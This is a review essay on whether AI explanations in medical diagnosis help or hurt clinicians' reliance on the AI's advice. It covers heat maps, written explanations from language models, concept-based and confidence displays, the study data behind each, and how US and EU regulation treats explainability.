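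The revealing cases give the warning view some support, as do the participants who found low-scoring maps useful when they rejected wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against it, at least for clinicians without special training, because their experiment assigned heat maps at random and used faults meant to be obvious. Kayser and colleagues had to sort whatever maps their network produced. A defender could reply that the clinicians needed to learn what to look for. That may be true, but then the heat map would not be enough of a warning by itself, and hospitals would have to teach clinicians to spot the faults and test whether they can.

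The age-based model illustrates the case for basing trust on validation. A developer could have exposed its bias by checking its predictions on elderly patients who didn't have pneumonia, without asking hundreds of clinicians to interpret explanations that highlighted the collarbone. Jabbour recommends validating models carefully to identify biased behaviour before they reach clinicians, which is close to what Afroogh and colleagues propose.

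In the same experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps did slightly better with both the standard and the biased models, but the differences were too small to matter much, so the results give no reason to ban heat maps. Heat maps shouldn't replace validation, though, because clinicians who saw them still lost about 9 points of accuracy when they used a biased model that validation should have kept out of use.

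## How expertise and written explanations change reliance

Neither more expertise nor a written explanation is sure to stop a reader from trusting a wrong diagnosis. Someone who knew more about reading X-rays might have realised that a model highlighting the collarbones wasn't relying on signs of pneumonia, but only if they used that knowledge to check the explanation. Written reasons are easier to understand than patches of colour, but a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

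### What a mismatch looks like in words

Suppose the AI gives a short written explanation instead of a heat map for the patient with pneumonia low in the left lung. The text might cite a sign that is absent, such as an opacity in the right lung. It might cite an ambiguous sign, such as "haziness beside the heart", which a doctor looking for pneumonia will probably see whether or not it is there. Or it might cite a true but hardly relevant fact, such as the patient's fever. The ambiguous sign is the closest thing in text to a mixed region, because readers can interpret it in whatever way supports the diagnosis.

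A false sentence can be easier to catch than a misplaced highlight, because a doctor can check a claim such as "opacity in the right lung". *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) gives an example with an obvious mismatch. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report offered as its explanation never mentions it. The report rules out acute disease of the heart and lungs, then describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs.

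Omissions are harder to notice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. One model recommended adenosine on the grounds that it is the standard first treatment. This is true in general, but adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The model's reasoning didn't mention the asthma, so a reader could agree with every sentence of it and still miss the problem.

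A written explanation can also be generated separately from the model it is meant to explain. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used an image classifier to diagnose skin conditions and GPT-4V, a separate language model, to explain the diagnoses. GPT-4V was given the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and told to justify that diagnosis, but it had no access to the classifier's internal signals. Text produced this way can be plausible and medically correct, but it can match the classifier's reasoning only by chance. If the classifier had relied on a ruler beside a mole, for example, GPT-4V would probably still have described the mole's border, whereas a Grad-CAM map might at least have highlighted the ruler.

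### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues tested people with different amounts of medical knowledge. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Ghassemi, who doubts that explanations can justify advice about individual patients, coauthored the study.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the AI's diagnosis and confidence, or to see these with a Grad-CAM heat map, photographs of similar lesions, or a few bullet points from GPT-4V. They also varied whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI.

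| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the advice was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Lay people with written explanations gained the most from right advice and lost the most from wrong advice. They followed the AI more closely but got no better at knowing when to follow it. The differences between text and the other formats could be due to chance when right and wrong advice are considered separately, but the gap between results with right and wrong advice was significantly larger with text than with the diagnosis alone. Participants who saw text alone in Kayser and colleagues' experiment also agreed with the advice more often than the others did.

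On these figures, written explanations would produce more correct answers than the diagnosis alone if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would then choose written explanations, even though they make the AI's errors more harmful.

These figures come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same changes of 13.4 and 21.1 points for the journal version, and the same 14.6-point loss when lay people saw wrong advice without an explanation.

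Three dermatologists rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. The dermatologists' agreement was only fair to moderate, so the division is rough. The following differences between low- and high-quality explanations are derived from the study's statistical model.

| Accuracy with low-quality rather than high-quality explanations | Advice is right (points) | Advice is wrong (points) |
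|---|---|---|
| Heat map | −2 | −9 |
| Similar images | +4 | −7 |
| Written explanation | +10 | −1 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, lay people seem to have done worse with bad heat maps than with good ones. The estimates are too uncertain to show that bad maps do extra harm, but there is no sign that they alerted people to the AI's errors. Someone who doesn't know what a melanoma looks like probably can't tell when a map highlights the wrong area.

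Lay people seem to have followed correct advice more readily when the written explanation was poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This makes some sense, because a vague statement gives the reader little to disagree with. When the advice was correct and the explanation poor, lay people did about 11 points better with text than with a heat map, so the fluent text helped them by making the explanation's weakness harder to notice.

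When the advice was wrong, text did clearly more harm than heat maps only if the explanations were high quality. Lay people then did 12 points worse with text than with heat maps. With low-quality explanations, they did 5 points worse, which was not a significant difference. Xu and colleagues ran eight comparisons of this kind, so one or two results could be due to chance. Still, a competent case for the wrong diagnosis may be more dangerous than a bad explanation in fluent prose.

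In one of their examples, the AI wrongly called an atypical mole a melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can be asymmetrical too. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present, despite instructions to list only criteria it was certain of. Checking only for invented signs would have missed most of these problems.

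### Were the physicians resilient?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition with no patient history and entered up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

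The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Only about half of them answered before seeing the AI's advice, or roughly 19 for each kind of explanation. Those 19 would together have made about 48 decisions with wrong advice. If they were initially right about 11.5% of those, only five or six decisions could get worse. The lay people who read written explanations lost 21.1 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or 30% of their correct answers. The same proportional loss among the physicians would be about two decisions, too few for a statistical test to detect.

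Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a patient has eczema, the doctor suspects psoriasis, and the AI suggests Lyme disease with a persuasive explanation. If the doctor switches to Lyme disease, the patient may get antibiotics for an infection they don't have, but accuracy won't change. To test resilience, the researchers would need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

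The physicians also often failed to use correct advice. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, so they ranked the AI's correct answer first in at most 42% of the cases where it gave one. They included the correct diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time. Many apparently kept their own first diagnosis and added the AI's below it. Hedging this way is reasonable, but it would protect a doctor's first answer from wrong advice even if the doctor couldn't tell that the advice was wrong.

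A comparison of physicians with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were statistically significant.

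But this measure of deference partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of answering incorrectly in both cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and would then usually be labeled deferential. A more skilled physician who also ignored the AI would be more likely to get one of them right and avoid the label. The study also found that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own, but this follows partly from the definition. Physicians probably do defer less than students, but we can't tell from these figures how much less.

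Columbia DBMI emphasises that the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the order. Physicians' final accuracy was also about the same either way.

Written explanations did not clearly help or harm the physicians' accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with text and 25.8 with the AI's diagnosis alone. DHInsights gives the same figures for the journal version. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. When the AI was right, physicians with high-quality heat maps did about 60 points better than those with high-quality text. The margin of error is wide (29 to 91 points), probably because few of the maps were rated high quality.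 With low-quality explanations, the difference was 12 points and not significant. When the AI was wrong, heat maps and text did not differ significantly at either quality level.

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without the AI. However, nearly all physicians were wrong without the AI, so their accuracy varied too little to expect a strong correlation anyway.

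### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment with radiologists avoids some of these problems by measuring how often they followed the AI and using cases closer to their own work. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

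Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They also did 7.2 points better than the group with a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points better than the group with a list. Neither of these groups significantly outperformed the radiologists without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists spotting errors more easily when they can see the AI's reasoning. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI (or as its first choice, when it gave a list) only partly support this explanation.

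| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice far less often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. So the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors. The comparison is also less reliable because the three formats were wrong for different patients. The step-by-step version was wrong for four of the 20 patients, the plain version for five, and the list's first choice for seven.

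The second column is the study's closest test of whether fluent reasoning conceals mistakes. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, radiologists given a plain diagnosis or a list followed the advice less often than when both were right. Those given step-by-step reasoning followed it slightly more often. Either they didn't notice the faulty reasoning or they had already reached the same diagnosis and didn't care. This kept them from under-relying on correct advice, but it also suggests that flawed reasoning would give them little warning of a wrong diagnosis.

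Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when asked to reason in steps, compared with 75% when asked for a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. They note that this excludes the patients for whom the AI's help probably mattered most.

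Rejecting the AI's advice didn't always lead to the right diagnosis either. The model with step-by-step reasoning was more accurate alone than the radiologists who used it, so the radiologists must have scored below 80%. Given how often they followed its right answers, they were right at most about 37% of the time on the four patients it got wrong. Yet they rejected its advice about those patients 70% of the time, so at least about 47% of those rejections must have ended in a different wrong diagnosis.

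Specialists benefited too, and were 13 points more accurate on patients within their own specialty with step-by-step reasoning than without AI. This overall figure doesn't show whether they were better than general radiologists at rejecting wrong advice. But the radiologists as a whole accepted between a quarter and four fifths of wrong diagnoses, depending on the format and explanation. Like the experiment with boxes and example images, this makes it hard to believe that expertise alone protects doctors.

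### Reports, heat maps and visible searches

Wagner and Schlippe compared visual and written explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses with 33 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 15% were medical students. They tested heat maps, boxes, written reports, chatbot conversations and combinations of these. For each format, participants saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses.

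Participants liked written reports better than heat maps, rating them 3.70 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 2.73 for heat maps and 3.24 for no explanation. Heat maps also led to the most false diagnoses, whereas one would expect fewer if they exposed errors that text conceals. The favourite format, a box combined with a report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. But each format included only one wrong AI diagnosis, so differences between formats might only reflect how hard each X-ray was. Wagner and Schlippe also don't report what participants would have diagnosed alone, so it's unclear how many of these errors the AI caused.

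Yan and colleagues tested whether physicians rely on written reasoning more appropriately when they can see where its evidence comes from. They compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The agentic version could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it displayed these steps. The other version had no such tools. In the asthma case, the agentic version at first favoured adenosine too, but then looked up its safety in asthma and recommended a different drug.

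Three physicians reviewed 315 cases between them. For each case, they ranked the final answers from the two versions and an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if it ranked first.

| | Agentic version | Version without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first (over-reliance) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers that physicians did not rank first (counted as rejection) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

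The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in rejection looks very large, but the ranking probably exaggerates it. When both versions gave the right answer, only one could come first, so the other counted as rejected even if the physician would have followed it. And when all three models were wrong, a wrong answer still had to come first. That must have happened often, because the agentic version was right in only 34.9% of cases.

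The physicians distinguished well between the agentic version's right and wrong answers, ranking about 95% of the right ones first, compared with 24% of the wrong ones. Their medical knowledge may explain this as much as the visible searches do, since they could recognise a good answer without reading how the model reached it.

They also compared the written reasoning, and in 50 of the 315 cases they did not prefer the agentic version's. In 21 of these, its reasoning was circular. In 15, it misapplied evidence it had found, and in ten it missed or invented something in the image. Misapplied evidence is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because the source is real and accurately reported but doesn't fit the patient. A citation lets a doctor check for this error, but only by opening the source and comparing it with the patient's record.

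## Whether better explanations or displays solve the problem

Researchers have proposed several remedies for misleading explanations, including linking an AI's claims to their sources. A good remedy helps clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while one that only raises trust makes them accept more advice whether it is right or wrong.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports separately how often dermatologists accepted correct AI advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). The AI's advice therefore corrected 139 mistakes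 and caused 82, and overall accuracy barely rose. Making these dermatologists more suspicious of the AI could have prevented at most 82 errors, while 1,245 errors remained because they didn't switch to the AI's correct answer.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals, who judged knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and other material before seeing the AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. They relied on the AI appropriately in well under half of cases, and ignoring it was a more common and more harmful problem than following it blindly. The physicians who saw boxes or example images had the opposite problem. Only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right when the AI was wrong. Because either error can be the main one, a remedy needs to be tested against both.

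### Explanations in clinical terms

A concept-based explanation uses terms that clinicians already know. In one design, the network first scores a list of findings and then bases its diagnosis on those scores alone. For the patient with pneumonia low in the left lung, it might score "opacity" at 0.9 and "fluid" at 0.6. If the formula for pneumonia multiplies these by 2 and 0.5, the opacity contributes 1.8 and the fluid 0.3. The doctor can see that the opacity counted six times as much. A red blob over both findings would not show this. Another method, the concept test, works with an ordinary network, and it led some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants to reject faulty networks.

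This solves part of the mixed-region problem, but the network can still use a shortcut when it scores a finding such as "opacity". If X-rays with a certain style of metal letter usually showed opacities in the training data, the network could give "opacity" a high score because of the letter. The doctor would see a sensible medical reason and no sign that the letter had affected the score. A heat map for the opacity score might reveal this, but it would be as hard to interpret as other heat maps.

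The largest study of concept-based explanations in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested a system for obstetric ultrasound with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. The system explained its advice by identifying anatomical landmarks and assessing image quality. Clinicians found the outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians can find an outline useful even when the advice is wrong, so the figure doesn't show that the explanations improved reliance.

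Studies of prostate MRI come closer to comparing heat maps with explanations based on concepts. Radiologists rated heat maps poorly in one study, and a companion study found that such maps didn't help radiologists detect lesions either. Another study gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on concepts and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring of how suspicious a lesion looked. Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as support for using concepts. But the studies had different designs, and seven radiologists is a very small sample.

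In a study of six clinicians, concept scores and comparisons with typical examples increased their confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. This weakens Ud Din and colleagues' case that concepts and examples are safer than heat maps and other attribution methods. They discuss the result under attribution methods, although it concerns the kinds of explanation they recommend instead.

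Chanda and colleagues' dermatology system also explained its diagnoses in familiar terms, but there was no sign that this made clinicians more critical of wrong diagnoses. An explanation can use terms clinicians recognise and still give a bad reason, and the earlier objection to optimising for plausibility also applies to choosing concepts because clinicians like them.

### Making clinicians weigh the evidence

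The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit went about it in different ways.

One study, with ten clinicians, used a "judicial" design, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis and leaves the clinician to decide. For the pneumonia patient, the evidence for pneumonia might include the opacity, the fever and the cough, while the evidence against it might include a left lung that looks smaller than it should, which would suggest a collapsed patch of lung instead. Ud Din and colleagues report that, compared with showing a single prediction, the design improved accuracy and made trust better match the quality of the advice.

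The other study, with 16 clinicians, used a "frictional" design, which deliberately makes agreeing with the AI take more effort. It showed similar past cases instead of a heat map justifying the answer. Doctors compared the patient's X-ray with these cases and worked out which it most resembled. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 48. Specialists benefited most, and Ud Din and colleagues report no sign of complacency.

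These results are promising but limited. Under the review's rules, a study with fewer than 20 clinicians can't be rated as having a low risk of bias. The 2.1-point rise is also an average, so it could come from accepting more correct advice, rejecting more incorrect advice, or both.

The judicial design also requires that the evidence for the right diagnosis usually look stronger than the evidence for the wrong one. If a system can always produce a fluent argument for either side, as a language model probably could, the doctor learns little from reading both.

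Showing people similar cases doesn't reliably make them more careful either. It gave the lay people judging moles no visible protection against wrong advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a related format, explanations based on typical images, with ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates cut the sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding the explanations didn't change how much they relied on the AI.

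Another option is a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that would change the AI's answer. This could help a doctor when the highlighted region contains both a wire and an opacity. If erasing the wire leaves the diagnosis at "pneumonia" but clearing the opacity changes it to "healthy", the network probably used the opacity. In the review's largest experiment, whose participants weren't medical experts, counterfactuals scored higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But these scores mostly reflect participants' opinions of the explanations, and higher trust is desirable only if the AI's advice is reliable.

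Designers can also make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* presents this as a possible protection against over-reliance. But all the participants in *Calibrating Reliance* gave their own answer first, and they mostly relied on the AI too little. The order may not be the cause, since the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, but a doctor who has already written down an answer has a reason to defend it.

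All these designs take time. If weighing two arguments adds 20 seconds to each X-ray, a radiologist who reads 90 in a day loses half an hour. Hospitals might reasonably reserve them for cases where the doctor and the AI disagree, because a second look helps most there.

### Telling clinicians when the system tends to fail

A display can also leave out the AI's reasons and report how likely the AI is to be right. The simplest version shows the network's confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared this version with other formats on visual reasoning puzzles.

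| | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |

On these figures, written explanations would produce more right answers only if the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. The contrast resembles the one seen in lay people judging moles, but this study found no statistical evidence that any format improved overall accuracy beyond showing the prediction alone, and its participants weren't diagnosing patients. In the dermatology study, clinicians' trust was almost identical whether the AI was confident or not, so displaying the AI's confidence doesn't guarantee that clinicians will take it into account.

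A network can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried showing people how often the AI had been right about similar cases. The AI predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right about 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to sort people into groups according to where the AI tended to make mistakes. For each new person, the display showed the AI's accuracy within that person's group.

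The test involved 272 American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. The task required no medical knowledge. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 people's incomes and learned after each answer whether they were right. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with its overall accuracy, its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people.

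Behzad and colleagues report that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people both helped participants tell when to trust it, with accuracy helping slightly more. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, draws lessons for physicians from what appears to be the same experiment. It states that overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, whereas Behzad and colleagues wrote that any information about performance improved them. The two accounts agree only that information about the particular case helped.

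According to the 2026 article, seeing the AI's accuracy on similar people was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That is surprising given how Behzad and colleagues chose the cases. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people, and for four of those eight both displays were deliberately misleading, with the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people both above 80%. An accuracy figure above the AI's average can't have been much of a warning. Perhaps it was less extreme than the confidence score, or perhaps participants who saw it learned to think harder about every case.

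*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested written descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions helped them notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. An equivalent for X-rays might read, "This system often reports a pneumothorax when the patient already has a chest tube." Without that warning, a doctor who sees a heat map colour the tube could mistake the colour for a sign of the disease.

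Someone has to find the faults before they can be described this way, and Chapagai and colleagues' results from Hanoi suggest that each hospital would have to look for them by testing the AI on its own patients.

 Chapagai and colleagues' results from Hanoi suggest that each hospital would have to look for them in its own patients.

Displaying the system's accuracy on similar past cases requires many confirmed diagnoses, especially if "similar" is defined narrowly. Suppose a hospital has 20 earlier X-rays like the patient's, and the system was right about 16. The display would show 80%, but the system's true accuracy on such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Using a broader group of X-rays would give a more stable estimate, but one less specific to the patient.

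Strong and colleagues found that 11 of the 57 studies that measured trust reported a good match between clinicians' trust and the AI's competence. Confidence signals, feedback on performance and the quality of explanations were among the factors that influenced the match. But three of the 11 also found some over-reliance or bias, for instance when explanations were very reassuring.

### Marks on brain scans

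A trial with brain scans shows how a remedy can partly succeed. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), describes the trial. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a trial with the same design in 2026, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026).

The 125 participants, from ten countries, were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and trainees. Each checked 50 CT scans for bleeding inside the skull three times, in separate sessions and in random order. They worked without AI in one session, with the AI's prediction in another, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan in a third. The AI was correct on 80% of the scans.

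Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Part of this gain comes from the prediction itself, because the comparison is with no AI at all. Participants also became more confident and found annotated advice more useful than the plain prediction, but they didn't read the scans significantly faster.

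Gaube and colleagues report no matching reduction in over-reliance, and Yesil's figures for accuracy and confidence all come from cases where the advice was correct. The annotations may work like the boxes on chest X-rays, by showing readers where to find a hard-to-see bleed. That is valuable in an emergency, but it doesn't show that readers would notice misplaced marks.

The trial's main conclusion is that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. That result depends partly on the AI's accuracy. With 40 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 15% of the right ones makes six mistakes, while one who accepts half of the wrong ones makes five. Accepting half of the wrong suggestions would be far more dangerous with a less accurate AI. Gaube and colleagues call for strategies that go beyond current explanations.

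### A realistic task in sleep medicine

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professionals mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings from a German clinic, a task close to their daily work. The AI suggested where arousals began, and the professionals could accept a suggestion, move it or ignore it. They worked without AI, with suggestions alone, or with suggestions and several explanations, including the AI's confidence at each moment, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and marks on the parts of the signal that had influenced it most. The AI helped either from the start or as a check after the professional had finished.

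Explained suggestions worked best as a later check, when the professionals' median performance at finding individual arousals was about 30% better than with unexplained suggestions. The explanations and the later check both took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because each condition used a different patient's recording and the AI was better at some recordings than others.

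| Condition | Arousals the AI found | False suggestions | AI's score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, no explanation | 245 of 290 | 146 | 0.79 |
| Later check, explained | 198 of 209 | 133 | 0.85 |
| From the start, no explanation | 192 of 233 | 71 | 0.80 |
| From the start, explained | 173 of 230 | 81 | 0.74 |

The most successful condition was also the one in which the AI performed best alone. This difference in AI performance is much smaller than 30%, so it could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

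The scoring also favours people who accept suggestions. Kraft and colleagues' main measure penalises missed arousals more than false ones, since a professional can delete a false suggestion. In the second recording, someone who accepted every suggestion, including all 133 false ones, would score 0.85, while someone who deleted every false suggestion but missed a fifth of the real arousals would score 0.83. The reference marks came from the same clinical standard that the AI had learned from, which also favours agreeing with the AI. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the explanations helped anyone reject wrong advice.

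One of the explanations, a chart of the signals that mattered most to the AI, put abdominal breathing movements, pulse and chest movements at the top, although the clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. Kraft and colleagues also acknowledged that their method might produce misleading marks for some signals. Participants were still willing to adopt the system, which suggests that these problems didn't deter them much, perhaps because they could check each suggestion against the brain waves themselves. The study can't show whether the confidence scores or the marks helped, because participants saw them together.

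### What regulators ask for

Ud Din and colleagues warn that regulators increasingly treat explainability as a safety measure, even though the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any explanation makes a system safer. The rules on explanations are somewhat less strict than their warning suggests.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so even a clear heat map can't exempt an X-ray tool. In joint transparency principles published in 2024, the American, Canadian and British regulators asked makers of devices that use machine learning to communicate each device's intended use, its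 performance and, when available, its logic.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing a system must also be able to override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties don't apply to medical devices before August 2027.

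A heat map that colours both the opacity and the wire would contribute little to any of this, because it shows the doctor where the network may have found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A maker could still meet the European requirements without a heat map, since the Act doesn't prescribe one. The Act requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. That information could be more useful than the map to a doctor deciding about a bedside X-ray.
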